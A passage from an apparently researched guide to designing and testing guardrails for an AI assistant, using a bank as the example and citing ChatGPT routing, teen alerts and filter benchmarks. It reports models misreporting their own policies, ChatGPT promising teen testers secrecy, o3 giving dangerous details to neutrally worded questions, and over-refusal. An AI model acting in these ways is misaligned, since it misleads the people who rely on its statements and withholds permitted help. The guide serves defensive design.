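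Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 28 September that the system might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that the system decided whether to switch for each message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Switching models one message at a time limits the effect of a false alarm. The rest of OpenAI's reply is less satisfactory, because users have to suspect a switch before they ask about it. OpenAI had also announced the router for acute distress, but "sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more. A label on every switched answer would have addressed the complaint about secrecy, though it might make some distressed people feel watched or rejected.

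OpenAI soon changed where it sent sensitive messages. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's default model was updated on 3 October to respond better to distress. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user has chosen the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. The purpose was to reply faster, which is sensible for someone in a crisis.

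It's unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models when it detects distress in late 2026. The safety summaries and the planned limits on violent content both change how the assistant answers without requiring a different model.

### A weaker model for dangerous questions

Anthropic's fallback for Claude Fable 5 sent blocked biology questions to an older, less capable model, whereas OpenAI's router sent distressed users to a model that should answer them better.

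Both designs make sense for the dangers they address. A distressed person needs a good reply, but a reply about biological weapons could be good enough to help someone grow a pathogen. An older model is less able to provide that help.

If the bank switches models at all, it should switch to a more capable one, as OpenAI does. A weaker model would probably give worse investment advice, and the customer might follow it anyway. A more capable model strictly instructed to explain investments but not recommend them would be safer, though it could be slower and more expensive.

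A fallback also has to exist everywhere the classifier runs, and Fable 5's was apparently missing from the API. A bank that builds a fallback for its website should check that its phone app has it too.

### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT can notify parents when their child seems to be in danger, if the parent's and child's accounts are linked. In 2025 OpenAI said that these alerts were rare and that both software and trained reviewers look for signs of serious self-harm before anyone contacts a parent. Parents don't normally see the conversations, and an alert contains only what they need to protect the child.

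In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions for users aged 13 to 17, and added alerts about eating disorders. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested it. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the nonprofit's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes more than 4,000 prompts. The testers ran a set of them in July and early August, then repeated them on the same kinds of account after the launch on 18 August.

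Testers sent ChatGPT 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders and received two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). One alert concerned suicide and self-harm and the other disordered eating, and neither was repeated as the conversations continued. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline number.

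The testers also set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and discussed these subjects for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts, which led the Youth AI Safety Institute to conclude that the alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. If that's right, the system could miss a teenager who describes a suicide plan in their first chat.

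OpenAI disputed the results, arguing that much of the testing took place before the family controls had fully launched and that linking accounts can take several hours because the company has to confirm the parent's identity. A wrong link could send a teenager's secrets to a stranger or an abuser. The company has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense replied that some of the accounts had been linked for over three hours and still produced no alerts.

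The figure of two in 450 overstates the failure, because a parent needs only one alert about a dangerous conversation, not one for every prompt, and some messages warrant a helpline number but not a call to the parents. A better denominator would be the number of conversations that should have led to an alert. OpenAI's explanation may also hold for some of the new accounts, since "several hours" could easily mean more than three. Common Sense could resolve much of the dispute by publishing when it linked each account and when it sent each message.

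The linking delay can't explain the other failures. After the launch, ChatGPT left out more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made, and those appear in the chat itself. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The institute takes money from philanthropists and technology companies, including some whose products it reviews, but says it has full control over its findings.

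Unreliable alerts can do harm if families trust them. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense's AI programmes, says parents would take OpenAI's announcements to mean that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble. A parent who believes this may watch less closely. Torney also reports that ChatGPT assured testers it wouldn't tell anybody about their conversations. An assistant connected to an alert system shouldn't make that promise, because some teenagers will confide in it as a result.

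### Alerts to friends and the police

An alert can require less evidence when the user has consented to it in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend, relative or carer, whom the company may notify after automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Because the user has agreed to this contact, a mistaken alert is likely to embarrass them but not betray their trust.

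Users do not normally consent to police alerts. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that the company sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban accounts. The company may then report the most serious threats to the police. ChatGPT gives suicidal users a crisis line instead, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. In September 2025, the company told Axios that it did not report self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

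OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week on a service that it says has more than a billion weekly users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline, and Bot Mutiny adds that it gave no breakdown. Outsiders can't judge whether the threshold for referral is too high or too low without knowing how many cases reviewers considered and how many referrals turned out to be justified. OpenAI plans to begin regular safety reports in early 2027.

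Some relatives of victims think the threshold has been too high. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's global affairs team had overruled recommendations to alert the police about the suspect, which the company denied (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). If the allegations are true, the detection worked and the failure was in deciding how to respond. A company can reduce that risk by setting a written threshold in advance and letting the trained reviewers apply it without approval from a team responsible for the company's reputation.

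### When reviewers can't keep up

Most of the strongest responses require a person to read the conversation first. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team at OpenAI cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review.

A service of this size could easily build up a backlog of cases. If the system flagged one in every 1,000 of a billion weekly users, and each case took five minutes to review, reviewers would need about 83,000 hours a week.

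- Flagged cases: 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 a week
- Reading time: 1,000,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 83,000 hours a week
- Reviewers needed, at 30 hours of reading each: about 2,800

The flag rate and reading time are invented, but other plausible values give similar results. A team of 50 could read 18,000 cases a week, or 1.8% of the total. The team could keep up only if the system flagged no more than about one user in 56,000.

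The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its guardrail stopped 288 of 10,000 messages. If that is one day's traffic and each case takes an adviser ten minutes, the bank needs 48 hours of staff time a day. Eight advisers could just cover that if each spent six hours a day on chats. With seven, the backlog would grow by 36 customers a day, reaching 180 by the end of a five-day week. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 1% would reduce the work to 31.5 hours a day, which six advisers could handle.

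Even a team with enough staff on average will have a queue, because cases arrive in bursts. For a single reviewer, with random arrivals and cases of varying length, a standard approximation is

average wait = average time per case × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that is busy. With five-minute cases, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time keeps people waiting 20 minutes on average. At 95% the wait is 95 minutes, already longer than OpenAI's one-hour commitment to parents. A large team that shares one queue does better than this, but it also needs some idle time to respond quickly.

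Companies can shorten the queue by combining flags from the same conversation into one case or by having a slower model check each flag before a person sees it. They can also use an algorithm to put the most serious cases first, as the US text-message helpline Crisis Text Line does. Ranking helps reviewers read urgent cases sooner, but a case the algorithm wrongly scores as mild may wait for hours or never reach a reviewer.

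### Handing the customer to staff

Handing over to a person helps only if the customer can reach one. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that bank chatbots can trap people in "doom loops" of repetitive, unhelpful replies with no way to reach a member of staff. A guardrail with a fixed refusal can easily create such a loop, since a customer who rewords the question keeps getting the same message. The bank could offer an adviser after the second refusal, even if the table above doesn't call for one.

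Some staff can do things that no assistant should do by itself. For example, British banks have an arrangement with the police, called the Banking Protocol, that lets branch staff ask for officers to come when they suspect a customer is being scammed. An assistant that detects the same signs could pause the payment, but an experienced employee is better placed to persuade a frightened customer that the caller is a criminal.

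Companies seldom publish what happens to customers after a guardrail passes them to staff, so some of the best evidence comes from a simulated clinic. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tested an AI medical assistant whose guardrail stops it from giving individualised advice. The assistant interviewed actors playing patients, then sent a doctor a case summary, a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, and a draft message to the patient. The doctor could edit all of this before the patient received any advice.

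The study compared this arrangement with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors who conducted the interviews under the same restriction. Across 60 scenarios, the assistant collected information and summarised cases better than either group, and the final decisions were better too. Doctors also spent less time reviewing its work than doctors in earlier research spent on full consultations. However, the clinicians weren't used to interviewing patients without giving advice, so the comparison probably favoured the assistant. The consultations were also text chats with actors, and real patients may leave before the doctor replies.

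The bank could use a similar handover for investment advice. The assistant would ask about the customer's savings, debts and plans, then send the adviser a summary with the transcript attached. The customer wouldn't have to repeat everything, and the adviser could check the original wording if the summary seemed wrong.

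## How do fixed rules interact with the model's own answer?

A fixed rule can block a message before the main model answers, change the answer afterwards, or add an instruction to the model's prompt. A company can also write the rule into the system prompt and leave the model to apply it. The best arrangement depends mostly on how well the main model handles sensitive questions without help, which varies widely between models.

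### One message, four arrangements

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant, "Should I invest in gold?", and the bank has a rule that fires on "gold".

If the rule blocks the message, the main model never runs and the customer gets the fixed reply about an adviser. The rule also blocks the question about the gold card's fee, and no later step can correct that mistake.

A rule can instead act on the model's draft. Suppose the draft reads, "Gold often holds its value when prices rise. I'd put about 10% of your savings into it. The price can also fall sharply." The rule could delete the second sentence, but if it mistakenly deleted the third instead, the customer would get a recommendation without its warning. Replacing the whole draft with the fixed reply avoids that risk but also removes two useful sentences about gold.

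A rule can also add a line to the prompt, such as "The customer may want investment advice. Explain the general risks, recommend nothing and offer an appointment." A false alarm does little harm, because a good model will still state the card's fee. But the rule no longer guarantees anything, since the model may not follow the added line. ChatGPT's safety summaries similarly give the model context for its reply. OpenAI uses them only for self-harm and harm to others, and may later try similar methods for biology or computer security.

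Finally, the bank could drop the outside rule and tell the model in its system prompt never to recommend investments. The savings question would then be treated the same as the gold question, because the model doesn't depend on a listed word. But if the model recommends an investment anyway, the bank has no other check to catch the mistake.

A bank that blocks messages should also put the rule in its system prompt. The word list misses the savings question, so the main model will answer it with only the system prompt as guidance.

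### What a blocked message leaves in the conversation

Suppose the bank blocks the gold question and the customer asks, "Is it risky, then?" This message contains no listed word, so it goes to the main model, along with whatever conversation history the developer keeps.

| What the app keeps | Likely effect on the next reply |
|---|---|
| The blocked question and the fixed reply | The model can explain the risks of gold |
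| Neither | The model has to ask what "it" means |
| Only the blocked question | The model may answer both questions and recommend gold |

When a rule sends a fixed reply, it is usually best to keep both the customer's message and that reply in the conversation history, although the model may treat the reply as its own earlier decision and go on refusing. If a rule edits the model's answer, the history should contain the version the customer read. For example, a rule might remove a suggestion to put 10% of savings into gold. If the history still contains that suggestion, the customer might ask "How do I start?" and get instructions for buying gold.

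A wrong answer can also affect later replies. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OffTopicEval*, using an assistant for human resources questions. After each model had answered a disguised off-topic question, the researchers asked it plainly off-topic ones. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0%, and Phi-4's from 87.6% to 58.7%. Two of the five models, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral 24B, barely changed. Removing a wrong answer from the conversation history might therefore prevent further mistakes, though the researchers didn't test this.

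### A benchmark of dangerous medical questions

Blocking a message also prevents the model from giving a good refusal. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,100 dangerous medical questions, 110 in each of ten categories such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to pregnant women. Language models drafted the questions, and reviewers with medical backgrounds rewrote or removed the weak ones. About 40% of the questions have a professional or forensic framing, such as a claim that the answer is for a toxicology report.

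The researchers also ran four guardrails on 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam dataset.

| Guardrail | Dangerous questions blocked, out of 1,100 | Recall | Harmless questions blocked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 1,085 | 98.6% | 74 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 3B | 1,063 | 96.6% | 38 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 1,044 | 94.9% | 53 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 506 | 46.0% | 2 |

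The recall figures here are calculated from the counts. The paper reports slightly higher recall for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, and its appendix gives lower false positive rates for three of the guardrails, including 1.3% for ShieldGemma. Small differences between rows therefore mean little. Llama Guard wrongly blocked one question about which drugs relieve breathing distress in palliative care.

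The next table shows the results when Llama Guard screened questions for four main models. The helpfulness score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher for replies that withhold dangerous details but still give useful medical guidance.

| Main model | Unsafe answers, alone | Unsafe answers, with Llama Guard | Safe helpfulness, alone | Safe helpfulness, with Llama Guard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.6% | 0.1% | 96.2 | 1.3 |
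| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 20.7% | 0.1% | 81.3 | 1.3 |
| Mistral, 7B | 38.9% | 0.1% | 65.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenBioLLM, 8B | 61.8% | 0.1% | 37.6 | 1.3 |

The filter prevented about 680 unsafe answers from OpenBioLLM, a model specialised in medicine. It prevented about 17 from Llama 3.1, but replaced more than a thousand of that model's replies, nearly all of them good refusals, with a standard message.

That exchange matters little if the user is planning a poisoning, but a lot if they are asking about an overdose and might respond to an explanation and an offer of help. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse in helpfulness to filtering at the input, but the wording of the block must be partly responsible. A standard message with an emergency number would presumably have scored higher, although it still couldn't address what the person had written.

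A filter had fewer unsafe answers to prevent with the stronger commercial models. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the questions and GPT-5.5 to 4.1%. A language model judged all these answers, and its judgments of which were unsafe matched those of human reviewers 91% of the time in a sample of 200.

### Two checks in sequence

A company can also combine two outside checks. In Rahbar and colleagues' customer service calls, keyword patterns had a recall of 0.625 and Gemini 3 Flash had a recall of 0.829. Suppose the bank runs the patterns first, sends whatever they miss to Gemini, and blocks a message if either check fires. A request for advice then gets through only if both checks miss it. If their errors are independent,

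combined recall = 1 − (1 − 0.625) × (1 − 0.829) ≈ 0.94

The false alarms add up in the same way. With rates of about 3.5% and 4%,

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − 0.035) × (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.07

The bank could instead block a message only if both checks flag it. Here are the results for 10,000 messages, 100 of which ask for advice.

| The bank blocks if | Requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless messages blocked, out of 9,900 | Share of blocks that are correct |
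|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The patterns fire | 63 | 345 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash fires | 83 | 401 | 17% |
| Either fires | 94 | about 730 | 11% |
| Both fire | 52 | about 14 | 79% |

Blocking a request when either check flags it catches 11 more requests than Gemini catches alone, but nearly doubles the false alarms. The bank could add an instruction to the prompt when either check flags a request, since a mistaken instruction does little harm, and end the chat only when both checks flag it.

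Checks seldom make independent errors, because some messages are hard for all of them. Suppose 70% of requests are plainly worded and 30% are indirect, like the savings question. The patterns catch 80% of the plain requests and 22% of the indirect ones, while the model catches 95% and 55%. With these invented rates, each check has almost the same overall recall as before, but together they now catch only 89% of requests. Most of the requests they miss are indirect. False alarms can overlap too, for example if both checks react to "gold card". That overlap helps the bank because the checks wrongly block fewer customers in total.

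The medical benchmark shows how much a moderation tool's misses can overlap with the main model's mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 46% of the dangerous questions. If its misses were unrelated to the main model's mistakes, it should also have removed 46% of the unsafe answers.

| Main model | Unsafe answers, alone | Expected with OpenAI's tool, if independent | Measured with OpenAI's tool |
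|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Med-V1, 3B | 11.0% | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 20.7% | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| Mistral, 7B | 38.9% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| OpenBioLLM, 8B | 61.8% | 33.4% | 34.0% |

With Llama 3.1, the tool blocked nearly half the questions without measurably reducing the unsafe answers. It probably caught the blatant questions, which the model was already refusing, and missed the well-disguised ones, which the model answered. It came closest to the expected result with OpenBioLLM, which answered most of the questions, blatant or not. A bank therefore can't reliably estimate the combined error rate by multiplying the rates from separate tests, and needs to run both layers on the same messages.

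### Rules in the system prompt

Early tests gave companies good reason not to rely on the system prompt alone. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added 1 to 20 simple rules to the prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required certain text under certain conditions. Success rates for GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and three other models approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though no user tried to break the rules. Prompts from real applications contained 5.1 rules on average.

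Those models are now old, and a bank's main rule, to stay on the subject, is simpler. Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 specialised assistants, each with lists of permitted and forbidden subjects. They tested whether models answered questions within the assistant's scope and refused ordinary exam questions on other subjects. The table shows results in English.

| Model | In-scope questions answered | Off-topic questions refused |
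|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3, 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

The best models would hardly need a separate filter for off-topic questions like these, while the worst answered almost anything. But a bank should expect lower refusal rates on questions about its own topic, such as requests for investment advice, because they are less obviously out of place in its chat than exam questions.

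The researchers also tested a reminder after each question telling the model to focus on the system prompt. Llama 3.3's refusals of off-topic questions rose from 69.7% to 98.4%, and it still answered 98.3% of in-scope questions. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite much too strict, and the share of in-scope questions it answered fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. A bank that adds instructions to its prompt should therefore test the model on ordinary questions as well as sensitive ones.

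The newest of these tests, *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), covers models from 2026. It tested 32 model configurations with users who asked for something the system prompt ruled out. On average, the models kept to limits on topics and opinions 93.8% of the time. GPT 5.4 scored 97.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.7%, but the tested Qwen 3 235B model scored only 72.6%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The high scores are more convincing because the researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company that may benefit from reports of weak models.

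The company's wording of the rule greatly affected compliance. On a set of direct requests covering several kinds of rule, models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. With added clauses, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, compliance rose to 93.2%. It fell to 85.0% when the prompt also required a particular refusal, because the model then had to follow the rule and give that refusal. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. If the bank's lawyers need an exact sentence, ordinary software should insert it.

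McCauley and colleagues used one user message per test, and rules may weaken in longer chats. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B kept 89% of its active constraints in its first reply and 65% in its eighth. Asking it to write down the current constraints before each answer made the results worse, and the lists it wrote were almost never right. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, so these figures don't show how a current model would behave.

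Rules about manner may be the hardest to enforce. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an assistant that helped people reflect during a randomised trial. Its behaviour changed with rules that could be checked by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply. But it asked gently challenging follow-up questions only 1.2% of the time, despite an instruction in its prompt to do so. By analogy, "never name a fund" should be easier for the bank's model to follow than "don't steer customers towards our products".

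Guard models can also have trouble applying a long policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested language models and guard models on written policies, including rules that depended on one another. The gpt-oss-safeguard models did much better when the researchers organised the relevant context and asked about one rule at a time, but still struggled with unfamiliar policy frameworks.

### Stated policies and actual behaviour

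A bank might ask a model how it handles sensitive questions. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether such answers are reliable. Mittal asked four models for their policies on 45 categories of harm, including what they would refuse and whether a professional reason would change their decision. Mittal then gave the models test prompts in fresh conversations and compared their responses with the stated policies.

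| Model | Consistency score | Categories with no clear policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.294 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.245 | 0% |

A score of 1 would mean that every scored response matched the stated policy. The most common mismatch was a stated policy of absolute refusal followed by compliance. For example, DeepSeek's stated policy was to always refuse requests about religious proselytising, but it complied with them. The score for o4-mini excludes the 13 categories for which it produced no testable policy. All four models' stated policies had the same type of rule in only five categories.

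The true gaps may be smaller. The software looked for 48 refusal phrases and counted a long reply with none of them as compliance, so it could have missed unusually worded refusals. DeepSeek, one of the models under test, also judged which type each policy was. Still, the lower scores are far enough from 1 that a bank shouldn't accept a model's description of itself as evidence of what it will do.

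Published policies are a better but incomplete guide. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully match its Model Spec, and *BMMS* (2026) found the same gap when it scored models against the two most detailed specifications that AI companies have published. It also found that 68.0% of the requirements in AI companies' specifications could be scored from a single response or action, compared with only 25.4% in regulations on conduct. If a bank copies its regulator's wording into a rule, much of that wording may therefore be too vague for a filter or a model to apply.

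### Training for safe partial answers

Until recently, developers mostly trained models either to answer a sensitive request in full or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of this method. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when a user asked in neutral language how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same details more bluntly. The model was reacting to how suspicious the question seemed, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

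OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out risky details, and a refusal with a reason and an alternative. During training, a grader scores each reply for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the scores:

reward = *h* × *s*

Here are invented scores for three replies to the question about investing in gold, under the bank's rule.

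| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Yes, put 20% of your savings into it." | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explains how gold behaves and offers an adviser | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a high helpfulness score can't make up for an unsafe reply. The grader also counts a clear explanation or a useful alternative as helpful, so a refusal that includes one can score higher than a bare refusal.

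The researchers compared a new version of a model with one trained to refuse. The two differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers compared their replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour and rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the new version's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the other version's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. But in OpenAI's automated tests, the new version did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

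The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. Among unsafe replies to biology prompts, 14.7% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version posed moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole difference.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal calculations while it runs, so that the model still refuses the same requests but explains why and suggests alternatives.

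OpenAI reports that inadequate ChatGPT responses on mental health fell by an estimated 65% to 80% after it updated the default model on 3 October 2025.

| Subject | Fall in inadequate responses, live use | Fall on difficult cases, clinicians' ratings | Automated test score, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
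| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

The columns use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other figures are relative to the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate for live use, so a fall of 65% could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. It also introduced other safeguards around the same time, including the router for sensitive messages, so training may not explain the whole fall in live use. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of ratings, which suggests that the right reply is often debatable.

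The update had little effect on the model's general accuracy. OpenAI found that the share of correct answers on a set of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

A guardrail can also check the main model's answer before the user sees it. Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that input checks block too much because they ignore whether the model would have answered safely. The model may respond to a harmful question with only a refusal or a warning about the law, but an input check would block the question anyway.

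The OutGuard paper covers models that accept images as well as text. It identifies five places for a check: on the original input, after the software encodes the image and text, after it converts the image into a form the language model can use, during the model's calculations, and on the finished reply. OutGuard itself works during the calculations. It trains small classifiers on the model's internal values, labeled by whether the resulting answer was harmful, and takes a majority vote of the classifiers.

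On the main test with a model called LLaVA, OutGuard missed 5.5% of harmful cases and wrongly blocked 7.5% of safe ones. When the researchers retrained a competing check, LoD, with the same answer-based labels, its wrongful blocks fell from 62.5% to 11.2%, but its misses rose from 0.3% to 9.5%.

OutGuard beat the other checks in the comparison but still did badly on harmless prompts that sound alarming. It blocked 58% of the safe XSTest prompts with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen 3.5. A bank couldn't use a guardrail that blocked most customer questions of this kind.

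OutGuard also needs access to the main model's internal values, which companies that rent a model over the internet don't normally have. The bank could run an ordinary classifier on the finished draft instead. It would have to hold each reply until the check finished, but OutGuard took only about a fifth of a second on average to reach a decision, so a small classifier needn't add a long delay.

### Fixed rules or the model's judgment

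A fixed block is most useful when the main model is unreliable. Suppose the main model follows the bank's rule on investment advice 98% of the time, roughly what the best models achieved on topic limits. It would give two bad answers per 100 requests. If its mistakes and the list's are independent, a block list with Rahbar and colleagues' error rates would prevent about 1.25 of those, but it would also block 345 harmless messages, or about 276 for each bad answer prevented. A model that followed the rule only 25% of the time would give 75 bad answers. The list would prevent about 47 of them and block about seven harmless messages for each one.

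The comparison is worse for the list if its errors overlap with the model's, because the list would then mostly catch requests that the good model already handles well. It would also replace many of that model's useful partial answers with a fixed message. For investment advice, blocking 276 people to prevent one poor recommendation would therefore be hard to justify.

A company that adapts its own model has more reason to keep an outside check. In the medical benchmark, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions, while a version that other developers had trained further on medical material did so for 61.2%. Another medical version did so for only 4.8%, so such a large increase isn't inevitable, but a company has to test its model to find out.

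Fixed rules also suit requirements that leave no room for judgment, such as a legally required sentence or a ban on using protected titles. They apply the same way in the fiftieth message as in the first.

If the model is capable, the bank could put its investment rule in the system prompt and tell the model to ignore attempts to override it. When the word list or classifier fires, it could add a reminder, and a check on the model's draft could substitute the fixed reply only if the draft recommended an investment. The model would then answer the gold card question even when the word list fired. The bank could keep outright blocks for dangers too serious to leave to the model, and mask card numbers before the model receives them.

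## How is a guardrail tested before and after launch?

A company can test a guardrail on labelled messages before launch and on samples of live messages afterwards. Published scores can't replace these tests, because a guardrail can perform very differently on different material. Google's guard model ShieldGemma caught about 10% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark and 95% in another.

### Building the test set

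The best test messages come from customers, because invented ones tend to be too tidy. A bank that hasn't launched its assistant can use emails, call transcripts and searches on its website. It needs a random sample to estimate how often the guardrail will block harmless messages. If only 1% of messages ask for investment advice, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten such requests, so the bank must collect more separately.

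If staff find requests for advice by searching for "invest", every request in the test will contain a word that the block list catches, so the test will overstate how well the list works. It would be better to use messages that ended up with an adviser, whatever their wording.

The bank can then write a paraphrase of each request and a look-alike that shares its words but has a different intent.

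| Request for advice | Paraphrase | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I invest in gold?" | "Is bullion a sensible home for my bonus?" | "How do gold funds invest?" |
| "Should I move my savings into a bond fund?" | "Would I be better off in bonds than cash?" | "How do I move savings into the bond fund I already own?" |
| "Can you recommend a fund?" | "Which of these would you pick?" | "Did your branch recommend this fund to my mother?" |

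The guardrail should get credit only if it both stops the request and passes its look-alike. A rule that blocks every message containing "fund" gets one message in the last pair right, but it doesn't distinguish between the two.

Choi and colleagues wrote pairs of harmful and harmless requests as examples for the language model that generated their test prompts. In one pair, the harmful request is for a guide to structuring a Ponzi scheme, and the harmless one is for advice on how investors can recognise one. Many of the harmful examples contain words such as "illicit", "defraud" or "bribe", so a word list could separate many of the pairs, but not a harder pair that lacks such words.

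If the bank uses some of its messages to tune the guardrail and keeps the rest for a final test, each message should go in the same set as its paraphrases. Otherwise the final test will contain rewordings of messages the bank has already used for tuning.

### Why labellers disagree

People disagree about labels because messages or rules are vague, or because some judgments take specialist knowledge. Rahbar and colleagues showed their labellers one remark at a time, without the rest of the call. They left 73 pairs of remark and topic out of the test. Most labellers found 45 of these ambiguous, and no answer had a majority for the other 28. Leaving out such cases makes the test cleaner but easier than real use, since a live guardrail has to handle every message.

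Medical questions seem especially hard to label. The three language models that labelled Choi and colleagues' material all gave the same label to 76% of the financial items and 69% of the legal ones, but to only half of the medical ones. One prompt was a question about how to perform Durkan's test, in which a clinician presses on a nerve in the wrist to check for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two models labelled it as unqualified professional advice and the third labelled it as a harmless question about a medical procedure, and both labels are reasonable.

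Disagreement limits how accurate any system can appear. Rahbar and colleagues' agreement score of 0.66 measures how far labellers agreed beyond chance:

agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 24% of pairs matching, two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree about 64% of the time (0.24² + 0.76²). Ignoring the "ambiguous" option, a chance-corrected score of 0.66 means two labellers agreed on about 88% of pairs. A guardrail that agreed with one labeller as often as a second labeller did would also score about 88%. Nobody could tell from one person's labels whether a system that scored 92% was really better.

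Taking a majority vote of the three labellers reduces errors. If their mistakes were independent, 88% agreement would mean that each labeller was wrong about 7% of the time and the majority about 1%. But their mistakes probably aren't independent, because a remark that confuses one labeller is likely to confuse the others.

Labelling errors distort measured recall most when the topic is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages ask for advice, and labellers wrongly mark 1% of the harmless messages as requests. The test set then has 199 messages labelled as requests, 99 of them harmless. A perfect guardrail would stop only the 100 real requests, so its measured recall would be about 50%. The bank should have a second person check every message labelled as a request before it relies on the recall figure.

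Labellers should also work without seeing a suggested answer. The bank employees who checked Choi and colleagues' financial prompts saw the language models' label next to each one, which may partly explain why they agreed with it so often. They also marked a prompt as unsafe only if it was clearly a request for something illegal. Under that rule, "Should I invest in gold?" is safe, so a bank that wants to block this question can't reuse the labels.

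### Setting the threshold from costs

The bank can decide when to block by comparing expected costs, as it did when choosing a response. If a false block costs *F*, a miss costs *M*, and *p* is the probability that a message asks for investment advice, blocking is cheaper if

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

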